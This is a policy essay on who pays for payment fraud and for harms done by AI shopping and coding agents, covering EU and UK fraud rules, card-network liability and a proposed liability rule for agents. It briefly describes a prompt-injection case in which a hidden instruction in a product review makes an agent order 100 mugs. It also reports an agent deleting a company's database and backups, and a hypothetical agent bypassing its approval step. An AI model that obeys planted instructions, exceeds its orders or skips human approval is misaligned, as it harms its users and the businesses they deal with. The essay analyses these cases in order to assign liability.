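The European Union made stronger checks compulsory through its second Payment Services Directive. Customers paying online must usually prove their identity with two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The approval must also be specific to the amount and the payee, much as Murdoch and Anderson had proposed. Regulators began enforcing this for online card payments around the end of 2020. The directive also puts the networks' principle into law by requiring a merchant or acquirer that does not accept the stronger check to reimburse the issuer for the resulting fraud.

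In their *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found that strong authentication still works well against the kinds of fraud it was designed to stop, especially on cards. Electronic Payments International reports that card fraud was seventeen times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law does not require strong authentication. This comparison does not isolate the effect of authentication, because merchants abroad may attract more thieves for other reasons, and banks may find foreign purchases harder to judge.

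Total payment fraud nevertheless rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. Cards accounted for about €1.3 billion of it, and bank transfers for more. Some criminals look for payments exempt from the check, such as small ones, and others persuade customers to approve the payment themselves.

For transfers, payments that passed the check can have a higher fraud rate than those that skipped it, according to Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit 2.5bn* (2025). Banks can skip the check for transfers they consider safe, such as those to a payee the customer has approved before, so the transfers they do check tend to be riskier. The higher rate therefore need not mean that the check does harm.

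Customers bore about 85% of fraud losses on transfers in 2024. Their share of card fraud losses varied widely and exceeded half in several countries (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk*, 2025). Customers bear so much of the loss on transfers because a customer who is tricked into making a payment has authorised it, so rules on unauthorised payments do not protect her.

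### Britain's refunds for tricked customers

Britain has tried to close that gap. Suppose a caller pretending to be from the police persuades a woman to transfer £10,000 to a "safe" account. Her bank follows her instructions, and the receiving bank only holds the thief's account. British consumers lost £460 million to this kind of fraud in 2023. Banks that had signed a voluntary code refunded 68% of their customers' losses, and most of the others refunded far less.

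Since 7 October 2024 her bank has had to refund her, normally within five business days, and the bank that received the money has had to cover half. Each would pay £5,000, although her bank could first deduct up to £100. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, describes the main limits. Banks can refuse to refund a customer who was not cautious enough, unless a vulnerability affected her ability to protect herself. The rule does not cover international transfers or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

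Refunds are compulsory only up to £85,000 per claim. The regulator had planned a £415,000 limit but lowered it after parts of the banking industry raised concerns, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. This looks like the political pressure Levitin described, although the lower limit still covers more than 99% of eligible claims.

Frontier Economics collected monthly data from banks and other payment firms that handle about 95% of the transfers. In the first year of the rule, the value of these scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses that customers got back, including losses from scams outside the rule, rose from 54% to 65%. For eligible claims, the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) puts refunds at 88% of the money lost, or £316 million in the eighteen months to March 2026.

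The rule began for every firm on the same day, so Frontier Economics had no control group, and its best evidence comes from comparing firms. Before the rule, a receiving bank generally paid nothing when a thief used one of its accounts. After it began, the five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. Firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve somewhat anyway, but many firms also told the evaluators that the rule had led them to strengthen their controls or to do so sooner.

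Douglass had worried that customers who bear no loss become careless. There is little sign of this in the British figures so far, since banks rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of caution. But only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the rule existed, and people are unlikely to become careless because of a protection they have not heard of. Some banks also said the caution test was hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless.

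It is unclear whether the rule has paid for itself. Firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. That benefit grows by £18 million if the first-year scams that victims had not yet reported follow the same pattern as the rest. But losses from international scams, which the rule does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, the net result, including the extra £18 million, is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics thinks the net result is probably positive, because international scams would have grown even without the rule.

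The banks' trade association, UK Finance (2026), disputes this account and reports that losses from these scams rose by 19% in 2025. Its total includes older frauds, because it counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, and it also includes business and international payments. But UK Finance is right that victims of investment and romance scams often take many months to realise what has happened, so an evaluation of the first year will miss many of those cases.

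UK Finance also objects that only banks pay refunds, although most scams begin on online platforms or by phone. A bank can hold a suspicious payment or close a thief's account, but it cannot take down the advertisement through which the thief found the victim. A platform that profits from the advertisement owes nothing under the British rule. The Payment Systems Regulator planned to open a formal consultation on changes in December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

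## Who pays when an AI agent makes a bad purchase

Britain's refund rule protects customers tricked by criminals, but a customer who lets an AI agent shop for her can lose money even when no criminal is involved. Suppose she gives the agent her card details and asks it to buy one $12 mug, and it buys 100 for $1,200. American law would protect her if the payment counted as "unauthorised", as it would if a thief had used her card. Whether it does depends on the kind of card and on why the agent bought so many.

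### When a payment is unauthorised

Regulation Z, the federal rule on credit cards, treats a charge as unauthorised if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card and the cardholder got no benefit from it. Actual authority is the permission she gave, which here covered buying one mug. Implied authority covers whatever the task reasonably requires, such as paying for postage. Apparent authority exists when her own conduct gives others good reason to think somebody is allowed to act for her, even if she has privately set limits.

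A federal appeals court applied that last doctrine in 1991 to a company that had let a pilot use its credit card to buy fuel and supplies for its jet. The company had approved purchases for its executives' flights, but the pilot also charged about $89,000 of expenses for charter flights. The court held that these charges were not unauthorised, because the company had given the pilot apparent authority by handing over the card. The mug shop is in much the same position as the fuel sellers, since it receives valid card details and cannot see that the customer asked for only one mug. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, concludes that the rule arguably covers an AI agent that exceeds its instructions.

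Regulation E, which covers debit cards, is harsher on customers. A payment does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave her card or login to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank that this person could no longer use it. Someone who lends a cousin her debit card to withdraw $50 has no claim against the bank if the cousin withdraws $500. The Consumer Bankers Association, an American trade group, warns that customers may likewise be liable for their agents' mistakes. The association has an interest in this interpretation because its members would otherwise have to pay, but the regulation's wording supports it.

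Both rules refer to a "person", and an AI agent is not one, but this probably doesn't help the customer. If the agent is only her tool, she made the payment herself, and if the company running the agent made it, she gave that company her card details.

### Three reasons for 100 mugs

| Why the agent bought 100 | Credit card | Debit card | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own error | Authorised, though she may be able to dispute the goods | Authorised | The customer, or the shop if her dispute succeeds |
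| A misleading page | Authorised, with good grounds for a dispute | Authorised, with a claim against the shop | The shop, if she pursues it |
| A criminal's hidden instruction | Unsettled | Unsettled, but the bank has a stronger argument | The shop that took the payment, or the customer if the payment counts as authorised |

If the agent simply made a mistake, a credit cardholder can still dispute goods that she did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. She would have to refuse the mugs promptly, and the shop would reply that it sent exactly what her agent ordered. If the issuer sides with her, it can usually recover the money from the shop through a chargeback. Goodwin warns merchants that customers who merely dislike an agent's choice will have a reason to say that they did not accept the goods or that the shop did not deliver them as agreed.

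The shop did nothing wrong in this case, so making it pay $1,200 would be hard to justify. But the loss may be much smaller than the price. If the shop takes back 99 mugs and the postage costs $60, only $60 is in dispute. A non-refundable purchase is a bigger problem. Goodwin's example is a flight booking that meets all of the user's stated conditions but leaves one hour between flights to clear customs and check the bags in again.

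Suppose the shop's page shows a single mug for $12 and mentions in tiny print that the minimum order is 100. The payment is still authorised, but the customer can say the shop misled her. It makes sense for the shop to pay, because it could have fixed the page for almost nothing. The case is harder if a person would have understood the page and only the agent misread it. The shop could then say it deceived nobody, and there is no settled standard for how clear a page must be to software.

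In the third case, a dishonest seller hides an instruction in a product review, telling any agent that reads it to order 100 mugs from the seller's shop. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. The customer gave the seller no authority, which suggests that the payment was unauthorised. But she had given the agent permission to shop, and the bank could rely on that.

The official commentary on Regulation E treats a payment as unauthorised if a thief obtained the card through fraud or robbery. But the mug seller never obtained the cardholder's details and only influenced the agent that had them. If the seller had stolen the card number from the agent's records and used it elsewhere, the case would be ordinary card fraud and the cardholder would get her money back. It would be odd for her protection to depend on which method the criminal used.

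### Consent in Britain and the EU

Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the form agreed with their bank. Frances Coyle's *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* explains that the payer usually gives this consent by entering a PIN or using a fingerprint, even if an AI chose the goods and filled the basket. A payer who approves a £1,200 basket without reading it will probably have to pay.

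A customer is better off if the agent paid without asking her, because her bank generally has to refund her where the law required strong authentication and nobody applied it. EU law follows the same pattern. Each approval is for a specific amount, so approving a €12 payment would not cover one for €1,200. That limit protects her best when the agent asks before every payment, which defeats much of the purpose of having an agent.

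Some payments don't need that check, such as when she lets the shop charge a stored card for whatever the agent orders. In Britain and the EU, if she authorised a payment taken by or through the seller without fixing the exact amount, she can ask for a refund within eight weeks if the amount was more than she could reasonably have expected. That rule could cover a charge for 100 mugs.

A buyer who paid with a British credit card can also claim from the card issuer if the shop's page was misleading. The issuer shares the shop's liability for misrepresentation or breach of contract, but only for items priced at more than £100 and up to £30,000. A single carton of mugs sold for £1,200 would qualify, but 100 mugs priced at £12 each would not.

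Bank transfers are riskier. Britain's refund rule and its caution test assume that a criminal deceived a human customer. If a criminal deceives the customer's AI agent instead, the customer exercises no judgment when the payment is made. Coyle thinks payment law, consumer law and product liability could all fail to cover such losses. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does not cover them, because it excludes purely financial loss.

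### What the card companies have done

American Express has promised to protect its cardholders against some errors by AI agents. For purchases that qualify, such a promise gives customers more protection than Regulation Z requires, as the networks' zero-liability promises did. American Express runs its own network and issues many of its own cards, so it needs agreement from fewer banks than Visa or Mastercard would.

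Visa and Mastercard have focused on identifying agents and limiting what they can do. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier*, Visa's system gives an agent credentials that both banks can verify during a payment. Mastercard's "Agent Tokens" replace the card number with a code linked to a particular agent, the customer's account and the permission she gave. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has a related system that helps websites tell approved agents from other bots.

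According to Goodwin, a company that offers agent payments on Visa's network must register with Visa, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match that instruction, and keep records of each transaction. If the mug customer had set a limit of $20 and the provider had enforced it, the $1,200 payment would have failed, leaving no loss to divide. The provider is well placed to take this precaution, which requires little effort.

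These rules are less useful once a bad payment has gone through. Goodwin thinks following them will probably protect a provider from network fines, but will not stop a user from suing it for exceeding her instructions. A fine would not by itself refund the user.

Few people have had to find out who pays in practice. In September 2026 Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said that people were using AI to shop but not yet to pay, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026). Even without AI payments, Visa processed more than 106 million disputes in 2025, up 35% since 2019, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026).

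### Signed instructions

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may be able to see what an agent spent but not what the customer told it to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to provide evidence of those instructions. Davis Wright Tremaine describes two digitally signed records, which Google calls mandates. The Intent Mandate records the user's instruction, including limits such as a maximum price. The Cart Mandate confirms the purchase, which either the user approved or the agent made within the user's limits.

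In the mug order, the two records could show where the error occurred. If the Intent Mandate allows one mug for up to $20 and the cart contains 100, the agent exceeded its instructions, and a shop that checked both records should have refused the order. If both records show 100, either the customer asked for the wrong number or the agent misunderstood her before it wrote anything down. A signature proves only that nobody has altered the record since it was signed, so it can't show whether the record matches what she meant.

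Such records could also hurt customers. British banks used correct PINs and passwords as evidence against people who denied making payments, and a signed mandate would be even more persuasive. Goodwin advises providers that a voice prompt or a ticked box is not enough, and that the record should show what the customer reviewed and when. Following this advice would help providers win disputes, and it would also protect customers if providers showed them a short, readable order before asking for approval.

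AP2 can help establish what happened, but the parties still need a rule on who pays. Even a perfect record that the agent exceeded the customer's limit of one mug would not by itself entitle the customer to money from anyone.

### The company behind the agent

Existing rules are fairly clear about customers and banks, but Goodwin finds that they do not resolve disputes between a user and the company that provides her agent. A court would have to examine what the user told the agent, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Few people would pay a lawyer to pursue a loss of $1,188.

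A New York enforcement attorney argued at a banking conference in November 2026 that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reported. There is a good economic case for this, because the provider has the instruction, controls the agent and could ask "Did you mean 100?" before paying, while the bank and the shop see only an order that looks valid. That question would have prevented the loss whether the agent made an error, misread the page or obeyed a hidden instruction.

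Providers can object that no user spells out every condition. If they had to pay whenever a customer disliked the result, careless and dishonest customers would take advantage, and constant requests for approval would make agents less useful. These problems are a reason to limit the provider's liability to clear breaches, such as exceeding a stated quantity or price, and leave matters of taste to the customer. The flight with the impossible connection would fall between the two.

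Chargebacks do not currently reach the agent provider, because it is usually neither the shop nor one of the banks. The developer of the underlying model may be a different company, and may have no contract with the card network even if Visa has registered the provider. A shop that lost $1,200 because of a flaw in the model would have to sue the developer or persuade the provider to pay. Goodwin notes that large merchants can shift this risk to agent providers by contract, but smaller ones have less bargaining power.

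Users have a contract with the provider, but its terms may leave them responsible for the agent's actions. Coyle expects British courts to treat many errors as poor service under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which offers remedies such as repeating the service or reducing the price. Repeating the service would do little for a user whose agent bought 100 mugs instead of one. She would have a stronger claim if the provider had promised neutral choices but knowingly ran an agent that favoured purchases that earned the provider more. Coyle thinks this could amount to fraud in rare cases.

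### Waller's speech and the regulators

Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, addressed these problems in a September 2026 speech at Sibos, a banking conference in Miami. Daly (2026), in *Fed's Waller Eyes Agentic AI Commerce*, reports that he distinguished agents that help people find products from those that also choose and pay. Waller wanted stronger safeguards for the second kind because it creates a greater risk of unintended purchases. Banks have long had to confirm that a buyer may use an account, and he said they would now have to confirm that an agent may pay on the buyer's behalf.

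Waller expected AI agents to be well suited to purchases between businesses, because companies often reorder the same goods under fixed rules, with approved suppliers and budget limits. But these purchases are usually larger, and the consumer protections in Regulations Z and E mostly don't apply to them. Goodwin explains that under the state laws governing business payment orders, a bank can generally hold a customer to a payment the customer never authorised if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

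Waller also asked who is liable when an agent buys the wrong thing, according to webindia123's *Agentic commerce could significantly reshape payments as adoption scales* (2026). He noted that banks had designed their fraud detection around human behaviour and might need to adjust it. An order for 100 mugs at four in the morning looks suspicious from a person but may be routine for an agent.

The speech did not assign the loss to anyone. In March 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority was still considering whether it needed new rules for agent payments, according to Shaping Tomorrow. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) reports that participants in July were told companies were building much of the infrastructure outside existing payment regulation. Mike Lozanoff, who runs merchant services at JPMorgan Chase, said it was unclear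 who would have to put things right if an agent bought something nobody had asked for (TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues*).

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A shop that expects trouble from agents may prefer to keep them out. Amazon tried to do this in November 2025 by suing Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for users. Amazon argued that, under federal and Californian hacking statutes, Perplexity needed Amazon's permission to enter customers' accounts, even if the customers had given theirs. A district court found that Amazon was likely to win and issued an injunction in March 2026.

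The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the injunction on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the result depended on how Comet works:

1. The browser runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon, as any browser does.
2. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions on where to go next, and the browser follows them.

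On these facts, the court held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The law firm ZwillGen quotes the court as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has similarly compared agents to hammers. A bank might use the same reasoning to argue that a customer whose agent bought 100 mugs had bought them herself.

The bank would be reading the decision too broadly, because the court said it was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, including tort. A court might also reach a different result for an agent that runs on its developer's servers and contacts Amazon from there.

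On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place after Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If that accusation concerns how Comet reaches Amazon and is correct, it could undermine the factual basis of the August ruling.

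Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. It complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant could not see people's passwords or payment methods. Amazon has a fair point about identification, since a shop must recognise an agent before it can ask it to confirm an unusual order, and the shop may still have to pay if the customer disputes the order. Amazon also has commercial reasons for keeping agents out, as it told Business Insider that they bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages.

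Amazon told Muse users in a notice that the agent's access broke conditions "to which our customers have agreed". If courts accept this contract argument, a customer who lets an agent shop for her may be breaching her own contract with Amazon, and her permission will not be enough to authorize the agent's access. The district court does not appear to have ruled on the amended complaint as of early December.

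## How far the card-fraud precedent carries over to AI harm

Card networks can write a rule about 100 unwanted mugs because the shop and both banks have agreed to follow their rules. Some writers think card fraud also holds a lesson for AI harms outside the payment system. *Schneier's Analogy* (Offline Report, 2019) recounts a talk that year in which Schneier compared the American $50 cap on cardholders' losses with the technology laws then before Congress. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser extends the comparison to AI agents. He notes that Regulation E and Britain's refund rule pushed fraud losses onto banks, which then paid for defences.

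Spelled out, the argument is:

1. When the rules put fraud losses on banks and merchants, those firms invested in preventing fraud.
2. This worked because they could measure the losses, price them and reduce them.
3. AI developers and deployers are in a similar position.
4. AI losses should therefore fall on developers and deployers, divided according to which safeguards each of them used.

### Other reasons for falling fraud

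The British refund rule is the best evidence that liability leads to prevention, because the firms that had received the most scam money improved most once they had to pay. In *Making Sense of Payments Policy in the Information Age* (2004), Mann finds the card industry's heavy spending on fraud prevention unsurprising, since American law puts almost all losses from unauthorised electronic payments on the firms that run the system. But companies also spend on security to keep nervous customers, and Zeltser lists liability as only one of four drivers.

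Fraud rates can also fall without anyone getting better at preventing fraud. In CyberSource's 2004 survey, smaller merchants lost 2.5% of their online revenue to fraud and the largest lost 1.1%. If the large merchants' share of sales rose from half to nine-tenths, the average would drop from 1.8% to about 1.2% even if no merchant changed anything. Surveys would also have missed shops that fraud had put out of business. No study seems to have separated these effects from the effect of liability. Liability alone is not enough to keep fraud down, because the rate of American debit card fraud more than doubled between 2011 and 2023 while merchants continued to bear most of the losses from online purchases.

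Small merchants are the hardest case for the argument. They paid for online fraud but could do little to prevent it beyond checking addresses and refusing suspicious orders. Levitin (2015) objects that economic models of card security usually assume two players and leave out the effects on everyone else.

Mann thinks losses in systems like these drop most when the system's operator pays, because only the operator can improve the technology. This suggests a narrower claim, that liability encourages prevention when it falls on a firm that can change the system. A small retailer that rents an AI agent can change the agent's permissions but not the model, so a rule that always charged the retailer would put it in the same position as the early web shops.

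### Measuring and pricing rare losses

An issuer that sees 1,000 frauds a month can soon tell whether a new filter works, because a fall to 900 is unlikely to be chance. Developers can do the same for common mistakes such as wrong refunds, but not for rare ones. Anthropic found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs. Suppose it added a safeguard and found only one break-in in the next 141,006. Even if the safeguard did nothing, there would be about a 20% chance of seeing one or none, assuming each break-in was independent of the others.

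Insurers also have trouble pricing AI risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites an April 2026 report that American state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Insurers would have less reason to exclude the risk if they could price it.

Some see this as temporary. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, point to Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia, where fire insurance rewarded safer building. Two of the three run an AI insurance company and the third advises it, so they have an interest in the answer. Tech Policy Press gives a more recent example from the 2010s, when insurers struggled to assess cyberattacks and safeguards such as multi-factor authentication, which asks for more than a password, became standard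 as a result. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are more sceptical. Their doubts seem well founded for rare harms, because an insurer can check whether a company uses multi-factor authentication but has no similar way to check whether a model will misuse other people's passwords.

Firms also need revenue to pay for the losses. According to an essay quoted on the link blog skybrian, Regulation E makes banks fund fraud protection, but Zelle, an American service for sending money between bank accounts, doesn't earn enough to cover its unusually high protection costs. Banks have been trying to renegotiate the rule as it applies to Zelle. Developers that give their models away would also struggle to cover losses.

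### Three harms compared

Card fraud had several features that made losses easy to divide. Most frauds were small, frequent and purely financial. Banks had full records of the payments, and victims had accounts that could be refunded. One network could also bind every firm and settle their disputes out of court, as Morriss and Korosec (2005) describe in *Private Dispute Resolution in the Card Context*. AI harms vary widely in how far they share these features.

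| | Mistaken purchase | Wrong refund or wiped database | Hacking spree or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and frequency | Mostly small and potentially common | Refunds small and common, databases larger and rarer | Rare and potentially enormous |
| Type of loss | Money | Money and data | Anything, including lives |
| Records | The payment, but not always the instruction | The deployer's logs, if it kept them | Scattered among several companies or missing |
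| Victim's account | With a bank | With the retailer for a refund, none for the toy-maker | Usually none |
| Who can bind the firms | The card network, except perhaps the model's developer | Nobody | Nobody |

A mistaken purchase is the AI harm closest to card fraud, because the payment already runs through the card system. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) explains that issuers in Britain commonly suspend or reverse a disputed credit card charge while they investigate, so they bear the short-term risk of an AI's mistake. Customers who pay in other ways are more exposed. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act might also help. According to Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025), the act, which 49 states have adopted, lets customers reverse some transactions made in error if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake, and no contract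 can take that right away. But the act dates from 1999 and fits a customer who mistypes an order better than one whose own agent orders too much.

A wrong refund is much closer to card fraud than a wiped database is. A customer who gets $20 instead of $200 has an account with the retailer, a receipt and an easy way to complain. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (2026) discusses an April 2026 case in which a coding agent running on Claude deleted a company's entire database and all its backups, which affected all of the company's customers. It asks whether the AI company or the company that gave the agent access should pay, and answers that perhaps all of them should, in varying degrees. The company that lost its database at least had a contract for the agent, unlike the toy-maker.

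The precedent applies least to a hacking spree or a death. Cooper and Zywicki argue that card systems should not aim for zero fraud, because preventing the last frauds would cost more than the losses it avoided. That is sensible when a refund fully compensates the victim, but no refund can compensate someone who has died. The largest AI disasters could also cost more than the developer and its insurers could pay, as an essay in Noema warns, and no bank has faced a card fraud on that scale.

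The case for charging companies is stronger for AI than for cards in one respect. Douglass notes that card rules assume nobody can recover the money from the thief, so an innocent party has to bear the loss. When an agent wipes a database by mistake, there is no thief, and the companies that built and deployed the agent can be sued. They may not have been careless, but unlike the toy-maker, they chose to run the agent.

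### Cooter and Rubin's three principles

The law professors Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin set out principles for dividing payment losses in *A Theory of Loss Allocation for Consumer Payments* (1987). Facciolo, in *Unauthorized Payment Transactions and Who Should Bear the Losses* (2008), lists them as loss spreading, loss reduction and loss imposition. Under these principles, a rule should assign losses to whoever can spread them widely, encourage people to prevent losses, and cost little to apply.

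The developer can spread the loss more easily than the retailer. If it has 100,000 business customers, the toy-maker's $50,000 loss comes to 50 cents each, whereas the same bill might close the retailer. Geistfeld's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* raises an objection that supporters of strict liability often miss. Many injured people already have insurance, such as health cover. If developers must insure against the same injuries, customers pay for both policies, one of them through higher prices, and the extra safety may not be worth the extra cost. This objection is serious for injuries, but it matters less for the toy-maker if its own policy excludes damage by AI, because then nobody insures the loss twice.

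Spreading losses also fails when many of them arrive together. Even payments now face this risk. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes banks that rely on the same supplier to score transactions for fraud, so one error could hit all of them at once.

The aim of reducing losses supports making more than one company responsible. *Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry* considers it highly unlikely that any one party in the card system can prevent losses at the lowest cost, and concludes that somebody has to define what each party must do. Both points also apply to the developer, the integrator and the retailer when AI causes harm.

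AI harms fall furthest short of the third principle, cheap settlement. Rubin argues in *The Code, the Consumer, and the Institutional Structure of the Common Law* (1997) that relying on private lawsuits often stops consumers from suing at all, and that a merchant will generally spend more on a case than the consumer can. A cardholder can avoid a lawsuit by calling her bank. Card disputes have faults too. In the mid-2000s Visa treated its chargeback rules as a trade secret, and a cardholder had no right to take part when two banks argued over her money.

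The second and third principles conflict. Encouraging care requires examining what each company did, which takes time and lawyers. Cooter and Rubin proposed leaving negligence out. They would make the bank strictly liable if it alone could reduce the loss. If the customer could also reduce it, they favoured "strict and divided liability, with a relatively low limit on the consumer portion".

Losing its order records for a week gives the toy-maker enough reason to keep backups, so it need not also bear the first $500 of its loss, as a literal application of the card rule might require. Mann similarly suggests that card customers take care anyway because getting money back is a nuisance, and the card networks have largely stopped charging them the $50.

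### A conditional rule for AI agents

A rule for AI could copy the way the card networks shift liability. For each kind of work, there would be a published list of approvals an agent must obtain from a person and logs its deployer must keep. When an agent harmed someone:

1. the deployer's insurer would pay the victim promptly, and the companies would argue afterwards;
2. the deployer would bear the cost if it had not kept the listed approvals and logs;
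3. the developer would bear the cost if the deployer had kept them.

As with card refunds and Britain's self-driving cars, the victim would not have to wait while the companies argued. Steps 2 and 3 would give both companies a reason to take care.

The American rule for businesses' bank transfers is similar in that who pays depends on whether the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure. In 2014 a federal appeals court made an escrow company bear a $440,000 theft, largely because it had declined the bank's offer to require two employees to approve each transfer. But a vague standard leads to litigation. Two years earlier, another appeals court had to examine a Maine bank's security questions in detail before holding that its procedure was not commercially reasonable. A short, specific list of required precautions would be cheaper to apply than a reasonableness standard.

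Suppose the list for customer-service agents requires that logs be kept for six months and that a person approve any deletion of records or login to a new system. In the original example, the retailer had closed for the weekend and nobody approved anything. Its insurer would pay the toy-maker $50,000, which the retailer would bear through its excess and later premiums. The retailer might complain that the integrator's product had no approval step. A shop with a stripe-only card reader could make the same complaint, but it still pays for counterfeit chip cards. Retailers would soon stop buying agents without the step, and integrators would have to add it.

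Now suppose the retailer had the approval step switched on and an employee on duty, but the developer's Friday update made the agent bypass that step. The logs show that the agent never asked for approval. The developer would then have to reimburse the retailer's insurer.

In a third version, the agent asks permission to delete the toy-maker's records, and the employee clicks "allow" on this, the 240th request of the day. The retailer kept the approvals and logs, so under the rule as written, the developer would pay for a deletion the retailer's own employee approved. The rule needs an exception for approved actions, provided that the request made clear what the agent was about to do. If the request described the deletion only as "tidy duplicate entries", the company that wrote the request should pay.

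The list should also match each safeguard to the harm it prevents. The chip rule shifted liability for counterfeit-card fraud, which chips prevent, but generally left liability for stolen cards unchanged. Similarly, a retailer that lost its logs for a Tuesday should not have to pay for an accident on Thursday if other records fully explain it.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) similarly proposes making an agent's provider responsible when the agent acts outside its permitted scope or the provider fails to keep required logs. Insurance, bonds and fast dispute resolution would support these rules. The proposal would also hold the platform that an agent visits responsible for negligence in its own basic security. The toy-maker might therefore be held responsible, because its password was sitting in an old email.

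The conditional rule would also stop the retailer from arguing to the toy-maker that the agent had gone beyond its job. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that a court might consider that argument without the rule, citing a 1978 Indian Supreme Court case in which an employee's fraud fell outside the course of employment.

The rule needs to say who the deployer is. Schneier asked whether Visa would take responsibility when its shopping agent bought something the customer didn't want. flyingpenguin's *Who is Liable for Flaws in an Op-Ed on AI Liability?* objected that the customer, who owns the agent just as she owns a Visa card, might be the deployer. For households, it would be simpler to treat the company that provides the agent as the deployer, since few people will keep six months of logs.

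Developers might accept such a rule. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes one developer's warning to investors that it may face claims "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent". Under the conditional rule, the developer would at least know which of those claims it had to pay.

### Who would write the list

The card networks could write their own rules and expel firms that broke them. AI has no such network, and the bodies now working on rules mostly come from the payments industry. In July 2026 a trade association formed a working group with HSBC on standards and liability for agent payments in Asia (Bacudo, 2026, *HSBC joins Asia AI payments group on liability rules*). Its members include banks, payment networks and technology platforms, and Electronic Payments International reports that its formal recommendations are due in November 2027. Linklaters (2026)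 report that China's payments association has told its members to explore a "Know Your Agent" check alongside their existing customer checks. Both efforts concern payments, so neither would help someone whose database an agent had wiped.

*Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry* argues that public bodies outside the system are unlikely to know enough to design better protection than private firms can. That may be right about technical detail, but firms that write their own standard can make it easy to meet. Facciolo gives the example of cheque law, which measures a bank's care by what other banks in the area do, so a customer can't complain that all of them did too little. Third parties would need seats on whatever body writes the list for AI, because they can't protect themselves by refusing to sign the contract. Lawmakers or a regulator would also have to give the list legal force,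 since no contract binds every deployer.

### Box-ticking and uncovered uses

Card security also shows how a good list of requirements can fail when enforcement is weak. The networks require merchants to follow a data-security standard, PCI DSS. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (2025) describes the standard as well designed but finds that many organisations do not comply. A merchant can keep taking cards, with only small penalties, even when both it and its acquirer know about a violation. The networks rely on acquirers to enforce the standard, but acquirers earn money from the merchants they are supposed to police. The study recommends independent monitoring and telling customers which organisations comply.

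AI approvals are even easier to fake, because an employee can click "allow" without reading the request. Airports have a similar problem with staff who watch X-ray screens all day, and some insert fake images of weapons to see who notices. An insurer could test the retailer's employee the same way, by occasionally sending a request to delete something that obviously should be kept.

Criminals moved card fraud to wherever the protection was weakest. Accidents involve no such intent, but businesses also look for weak spots when they want to avoid a cost. Schneier accepts that liability could make many uses of AI unprofitable, including AI lawyers and doctors, and is content with that. Some of those uses would stop, but others would probably move to free models running on a company's own computers. If a retailer switched to one of these models, there might be no developer able to pay for the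 harm it caused, so the rule would have to leave the whole loss with the retailer, however good its logs were.
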